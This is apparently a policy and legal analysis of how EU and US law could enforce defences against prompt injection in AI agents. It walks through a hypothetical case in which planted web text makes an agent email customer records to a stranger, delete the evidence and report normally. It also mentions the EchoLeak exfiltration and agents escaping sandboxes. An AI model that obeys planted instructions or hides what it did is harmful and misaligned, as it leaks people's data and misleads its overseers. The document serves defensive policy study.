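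The nearest equivalent to prompt injection in payments is a scam in which a criminal persuades a customer to send the money, for example by posing as the customer's bank and asking for an urgent transfer to a "safe" account. Strong authentication does not stop this, because the real customer authenticates the payment. The EBA reports that such scams are growing and will need new countermeasures. Losses on credit transfers came to €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of that, mainly because criminals had tricked them. A sceptic can fairly say that Europe's authentication rule worked against criminals posing as customers but did not solve the problem most like prompt injection.

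This is a strong objection to citing the 80% fall in counterfeit fraud as a forecast for agents. It also gives reason to doubt rules that rely on user approval, since an approval request is much closer to strong authentication than isolation is. But isolation limits the damage after someone has fooled the agent. A bank would be applying the same idea if it held large transfers to new accounts until the next day, which might stop some of the scams that a second proof of identity cannot.

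Isolation also makes an agent less useful, whereas chip cards did not limit what shoppers could buy. A coding agent that cannot read a stranger's bug report fixes fewer bugs, so firms would have a stronger motive to evade an isolation rule than merchants had to avoid chip terminals. Strong authentication is a better precedent because it also inconvenienced customers, and the EU made it more tolerable by exempting some low-risk payments. An isolation rule would probably need exemptions too, with the strictest duties only for agents that can do serious damage.

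### A liability shift for agents that pay

Payment networks and banks could follow the example of the American card rule and decide by contract, without legislators or judges, who bears the loss when a hijacked agent pays the wrong person. The agent's developer would pay if it had no code limiting new payees, and a customer who had switched that protection off would pay instead. The small company that lost $4,000 might then recover it through an ordinary payment dispute, without proving negligence or getting past the economic loss rule.

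This would need some changes to the payment system. A card network can tell whether a terminal read a chip, but it may not know that an agent made a payment or which protections the agent had. Many agent developers also have no contract with a card network, so the network would have to bind them through the merchants or banks they work with. These problems seem easier to solve than defining isolation for every kind of agent, because the rule would cover only payments and depend on only one protection. It would also attach a financial cost to doing nothing, unlike CISA's pledge, whose signatories choose how to measure their own progress.

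A contract rule of this kind could not address a leak like EchoLeak. When an assistant sends a company's files to a stranger, no network records the event, no statement shows an amount, and the people whose details were in the files have no contract with anyone involved. The nearest precedents for those losses are the device laws, which set a requirement that products must meet before sale and rely on a public authority to enforce it.

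## Can a requirement be enforced?

A leak from an AI agent may leave nothing that the victim recognises, unlike a faulty card payment, which the customer sees on a statement and complains about. A public authority could therefore have every power it needs and still never learn of the leak.

Suppose a software firm in Portugal with 20 employees sells an agent that researches business contacts. Customers install it as an app, and the firm rents the language model inside it from a large American company. A furniture dealer in France connects the agent to its email and customer records, then asks it to look up a supplier. Someone has hidden an instruction on a web page about the supplier, and the agent follows it by emailing 3,000 customer records to a stranger. The agent also gives the dealer an ordinary report.

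### Noticing the leak

The dealer is unlikely to notice. The email may still be in the dealer's sent folder, unless the hidden text also included an instruction to delete it. Some of the dealer's customers may get fraudulent calls months later, but they have no reason to connect the calls with a furniture shop.

The developer is better placed, because it may hold records of what its agents do. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities once they become aware of them. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that a manufacturer might learn of these through, for example, a customer's complaint, a researcher's report or its own monitoring, but that the reporting duty does not require such monitoring. A developer that keeps few logs therefore has less to report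 than a careful competitor. This should improve from December 2027, when the Act will require products to record relevant internal activity, although users will be able to opt out.

It is also hard to say when the developer became aware. Suppose the dealer forwards a complaint on Tuesday and an engineer finds the suspicious email on Thursday. The clock probably starts on Thursday, because the Commission's test is whether an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). But the official reporting platform does not record when the manufacturer became aware, so an authority that suspected a delay would have to rely mostly on documents the developer wrote.

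### Whether the developer must report it

Under the Act, a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission. The hidden text and the sent email would be good evidence of that, and the dealer gave no permission. The developer could still argue that its agent had no vulnerability, only a model that sometimes obeys planted text, as all current models do. That argument is weaker here than it was over "known exploitable vulnerabilities", because an attacker has used a route from planted text to harm. In the earlier case, a manufacturer could object that nobody had shown such a route.

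The Act also offers a simpler ground for reporting, one that does not depend on finding a vulnerability. In the text reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the confidentiality of sensitive or important data. An incident in which an agent emails customer records to a stranger seems to meet this definition, so the developer should probably report the leak whether or not the first argument holds.

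The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reporting platform but has given little guidance on this point. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in August 2026, does not mention AI and refers readers to the Commission for the meaning of "actively exploited". ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such vulnerabilities as "currently exploited", which might suggest that a single attack last week does not count. The Act's wording covers past exploitation and would prevail over ENISA's description. The January 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ has no questions about AI agents.

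There is also little commentary. The news site Forkast lists prompt injection among the threats that manufacturers may have to report. On the same site, Nair (2026), in *Thursday’s CRA Deadline Forces AI Companies to Report Vulnerabilities*, argues that the Act does not fit agents that misbehave through "goal drift" or misalignment. That may be true of an agent that goes wrong on its own, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but the furniture dealer's case involved an attacker.

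Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak as an actively exploited vulnerability, though it could have reported it voluntarily. The Commission's FAQ excludes flaws that researchers find in good faith if there is no evidence of earlier malicious use. Mandatory reports will therefore include little about the attacks that researchers have studied most closely and more about attacks that victims happened to discover.

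#### The model supplier and web-only agents

The American company that supplied the model may have no duty to report. According to the FAQ, when an exploited flaw comes from a component, the manufacturers of the product and the component must both report it, provided the component was itself placed on the market. But according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, software that runs remotely for users regularly falls outside the Act. A model that the Portuguese firm reaches over the internet may count as a service and so fall outside the Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act keeps the two providers' duties separate, because it treats the model and the agent built on it as separate objects.

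The component rule gives developers one modest reason to isolate their agents. If a manufacturer knows of a flaw in a component but attackers cannot exploit it in the finished product, the manufacturer does not have to report it to the authorities. A developer could rely on this exemption if their code stops the model from emailing records even when malicious input has manipulated it.

If the Portuguese firm offered its agent only through a website, it might have no duty to report under EU cybersecurity law. According to the Act's recitals, cloud services fall under a separate directive, NIS2, which covers only those of medium-sized or larger firms. Under data protection law, the dealer would still generally have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak. It would also have to tell its customers if the risk to them was high.

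### What the authorities could do

The developer would send its report through ENISA's platform to the incident response team in Portugal. That team can pass it to teams in other countries and to the market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Markovic (2026) reported in September that the platform was running, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report on an incident follows within a month and must give the type of threat or likely root cause. Until then, a developer could describe the leak in general terms without mentioning planted text. The form has no field for the tools the agent could use.

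Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, write the technical documentation and declare that they comply. No outsider is likely to have examined the agent at that stage, so an isolation requirement would depend at first on the developer's own judgment of the agent's design.

A surveillance authority can test that judgment later. It can obtain internal documents on a product's design and development by making a reasoned request. It must evaluate any product that it has sufficient reason to think poses a significant risk, and it can order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product that does not comply. Authorities must also carry out coordinated "sweeps" of chosen kinds of product, in which inspectors may buy products under a false identity. A sweep would suit agents well, because inspectors could install several contact-research apps, plant the same harmless instruction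 on a web page and see which apps followed it.

The developer's risk assessment would probably be the most useful document for an inspector. Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance does not let a manufacturer judge risks by its own tolerance or by cost. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance isn't binding, but it would help an inspector respond to a developer who argued that isolation was too expensive. No harmonised standard under the Act had appeared in the *Official Journal* by 27 July 2026, so without the guidance they would be arguing over the Act's general wording.

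#### Dates and fines

The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, but the rest of the Act takes effect only on 11 December 2027, apparently including the articles on surveillance and fines. Until then, a developer that hides a leak seems to break the law without risking a fine under the Act. Products on sale by that date also avoid the design requirements unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification.

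| | Leak in January 2027 | Leak in January 2028, agent on sale since 2026 and not substantially modified | Leak in January 2028, agent first sold that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the agent's design meet the Act's requirements? | No | No | Yes |
| Can an authority fine the developer under the Act? | Apparently not | Yes, for failing to report | Yes, for failing to report or for a non-compliant design |

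The exemption for older products may not cover many agents for long, since developers update them constantly. According to Orrick, an update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or significantly alters its risks. Adding an email tool to an agent that could previously only search the web would probably qualify. But Orrick also reports that such a change does not require the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance.

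Fines for breaching the security requirements or the reporting duty can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €2.5 billion. If the Portuguese firm has a turnover of €2 million, 2.5% is €50,000, so its maximum fine is €15 million. An authority is unlikely to impose that much, because it must take the firm's size into account. Such a firm might worry more about an order to withdraw the agent.

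The Act also exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not the 72-hour deadline. The exemption's original wording left out the paragraph that contains those fines, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed the mistake.

A fine does not compensate the dealer or its customers, but the dealer can sue under its contract, and consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches that harm consumers' collective interests. To encourage firms to report, the Act provides that reporting alone does not increase their liability. A developer may still hesitate to report, because its report can reach the authority that would investigate it.

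### The Federal Trade Commission

If the developer and the dealer were American, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without any new statute. The FTC Act prohibits unfair as well as deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The dealer's customers could not have avoided this leak, because they had no say in which agent the dealer used.

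The hotel group Wyndham challenged whether this power covers computer security. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable form and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what it expected. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a company needs fair notice only that a court could find its conduct unfair, and that Wyndham could hardly claim to lack such notice after the second break-in.

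Public warnings about prompt injection would make it hard for an agent's developer to claim surprise either. Khanna also cites the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, over an SQL injection attack, as a precedent for a duty to defend against known attacks. But that case rested on claims Guess had made about its security, so Wyndham is the better precedent for the FTC to use against a developer that made no such claims.

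#### Why LabMD favours a specific duty

A later case shows that a general duty can be too vague to enforce. LabMD was a medical testing laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck the order down because it did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice. A judge asked to enforce it would have had to work out what reasonable security was.

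The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, so the order's wording matters. An order to "take reasonable care against prompt injection" could fail as LabMD's did. An order could instead prohibit the developer's agent from sending customer records to an address found only in outside text, unless ordinary code or a person has checked the address. The developer would then know what to stop doing, and a judge could find a breach from one email and the record of how the agent got the address.

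LabMD supports the narrow point that someone has to turn a general duty into a specific one before anyone can enforce it. If a legislature doesn't do this, an agency or a judge will have to, one company at a time. The case doesn't show that the law itself must be that specific, because the court assumed, without deciding, that the laboratory's conduct had been unfair, and objected only to the remedy. The FTC has since written more detailed orders that name measures such as multi-factor authentication. It could therefore impose isolation on one developer after a leak even if Congress never required it of all developers.

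#### Ferguson on agents and audit trails

The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has opposed broad uses of the agency's power over AI. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and that the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. At an event on 25 September 2026, he argued that existing law should come before any new law. He also objected to talking about agents as if they were people, because that could help companies avoid responsibility. He suggested that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

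Ferguson's remark is a good answer to a developer that blames its own agent, but prompt injection complicates it, because the stranger who planted the text also gave the agent instructions. The remark does not settle how much of the blame belongs to the developer for letting a stranger do this.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard that will require companies to keep permanent records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. A conference remark seems too little to create a standard, though a prudent company might well act on it.

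The FTC's reported investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR may show what the agency expects in practice. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. Sandbox escapes are a different problem from planted text, but investigators would need many of the same records. The FTC has not yet brought a case that shows whether it considers an agent without isolation unfair.

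### What a log can prove

The records that Zweifel-Keegan recommends would show that the furniture dealer authorised some research and that the agent had permission to send email. They would not be enough to explain the leak, because they would not identify the text that made the agent send customer records.

A fuller log would include everything the agent read. It might show that the agent opened the supplier's page at 10:02 and sent the records at 10:03. That timing suggests the page led the agent to send them, but the agent had read other pages too, and a log does not record which words influenced the model. The model may have written out its reasoning, but that account can leave out the real cause, especially if the hidden text told the agent to conceal it.

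An investigator could get better evidence by running the task many times, with and without the hidden text. If the agent leaks the records in 40 of 100 runs with the text and in none of 100 runs without it, the text very probably caused the leak. Single runs would prove little, because a model can behave differently each time. The test also requires a saved copy of the page, because the attacker may have changed the original, and access to the same version of the model, which its supplier may have retired. But a log of everything the agent reads would contain the dealer's customer records, which would make the log worth stealing.

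Isolation can make the cause easier to prove. A system like CaMeL tags each value with its source, so its records would show directly that the stranger's address came from the web page. Even a simple check on recipients would record whether it blocked or allowed the address.

A specific duty also reduces what an investigator has to prove. If the law prohibits sending private records to an address taken from outside text without first checking the address, the investigator has to show where the address came from and that it wasn't checked. The investigator doesn't have to explain why the model followed the text's instructions. A victim suing for negligence would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused the loss.

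### What an inspector can verify

Little of this evidence is public. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 products and found that only four had published a safety document covering the agent itself as well as the model inside it. To judge the risk from prompt injection, an outsider most needs information about the agent, because its tools and permissions determine how much harm planted text can do. Customers and journalists therefore cannot check compliance from published documents, and enforcing any isolation rule would depend on an authority's power to demand private ones.

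An inspector who has the code could find the part that approves each email and confirm that the model cannot skip it. The inspector would then check the settings, since a customer may have switched the protection off or connected another tool that sends data by a different route. If part of the agent runs on the developer's servers, the inspector would also need evidence that those servers run the code the developer supplied, and the developer could still change that code the next day.

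An inspector could not confirm compliance just by reading the design. Jing ran tests on a system for controlling agents and found four faults that design reviews had missed. The system's audit log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. An inspector would therefore have to attack the agent and then check that the log had recorded the attack.

A competent inspector might check the Portuguese firm's agent in a few days if the law covered only where email can go. Tracing every route by which data could leave an office assistant would take far longer. The Cyber Resilience Act requires member states to give surveillance authorities adequate money and skilled staff, but it doesn't specify how much or how many, and those authorities will also be responsible for routers, toys and much other software. The FTC had about 1,200 employees in 2025 for all its work, including merger reviews.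 People with the skills to analyze an agent can earn more at the companies that build them.

Regulators with few experts would do best to check many products against a narrow rule. They could test the most popular agents with a standard set of planted messages and save full inspections for those that fail. This would miss weaknesses to cleverer attacks, but it would catch a developer that had installed no protection.

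### Agents without a manufacturer, and suppliers abroad

Suppose an employee of the furniture dealer had built the agent from a free framework and two free connectors, one for email and one for web pages. The Cyber Resilience Act could then be enforced against almost nobody, since volunteers who publish free software generally have no duties under it. Even a company that offers both a free and a paid version has only a steward's lighter duties for the free one, according to Orrick, and authorities cannot fine stewards. Someone who assembles components into a new product for sale becomes its manufacturer, but this would not cover the dealer, because it does not sell the agent.

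The data protection authority could still act against the dealer, but it might end up fining the party that understood the technology least. A better target may be the app in which people connect their tools. Many users combine tools inside an assistant sold by a large company, and each request to a tool passes through that company's software. The company cannot foresee every combination, but it could require the user's approval before the app sends private data to an address taken from an outside page. This would not cover users who run everything on free software.

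A requirement is easier to enforce against foreign developers that sell openly in Europe. According to the Commission's FAQ, a manufacturer outside the EU needs a responsible party inside it, such as an importer or an authorised representative. An authorised representative keeps the documents and cooperates with inspectors, but the Act does not let a manufacturer delegate its main design duties. An authority can therefore question someone in Europe about a design, although only an engineer abroad can change it, and can restrict sales if the answer is inadequate.

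A developer with no European presence could ignore all this and offer its agent for download from its own website. An authority could declare the agent unlawful and ask app stores to remove it, but would struggle to collect a fine. Every product law has this weakness. Large companies have too much business in Europe to do this, but the objection is stronger for small coding tools, which programmers often download directly.

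### Insurers as enforcers

An insurer can ask questions that a regulator has no time for. Before covering the Portuguese firm, it could ask whether the agent can email private records to an address it found on a web page, and it could refuse cover or send someone to test the answer. The Act's recitals prevent EU member states from adding their own security requirements for the sale of products the Act covers, but insurers and customers can make their contracts depend on stricter protection than the Act requires.

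Insurers already enforce the use of multi-factor authentication in this way. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company's application had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case gave other companies a reason to fill in their applications truthfully, without a regulator having to inspect anything.

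Both sides can test the answer to a question about one action, such as whether the agent can pay a new account without a check. A question about isolation would be harder to answer accurately, because a small firm may believe that two separate models count even though a stranger's address can still pass between them. Asking "Is your agent secure against prompt injection?" would invite disputes after every loss.

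Insurers also enforce only against firms that buy cover, and their interests differ from the victims'. An insurer that learns after a leak that the developer gave a false answer may save money by cancelling the policy. The developer then has to pay any damages itself, and a firm with 20 employees may not be able to. A law could require developers of the riskiest agents to carry insurance and stop insurers from refusing to pay third parties because of a developer's false answers, as many countries do for car insurance. The insurer would pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from the developer, so it would have good reason to test the agent before selling the policy.
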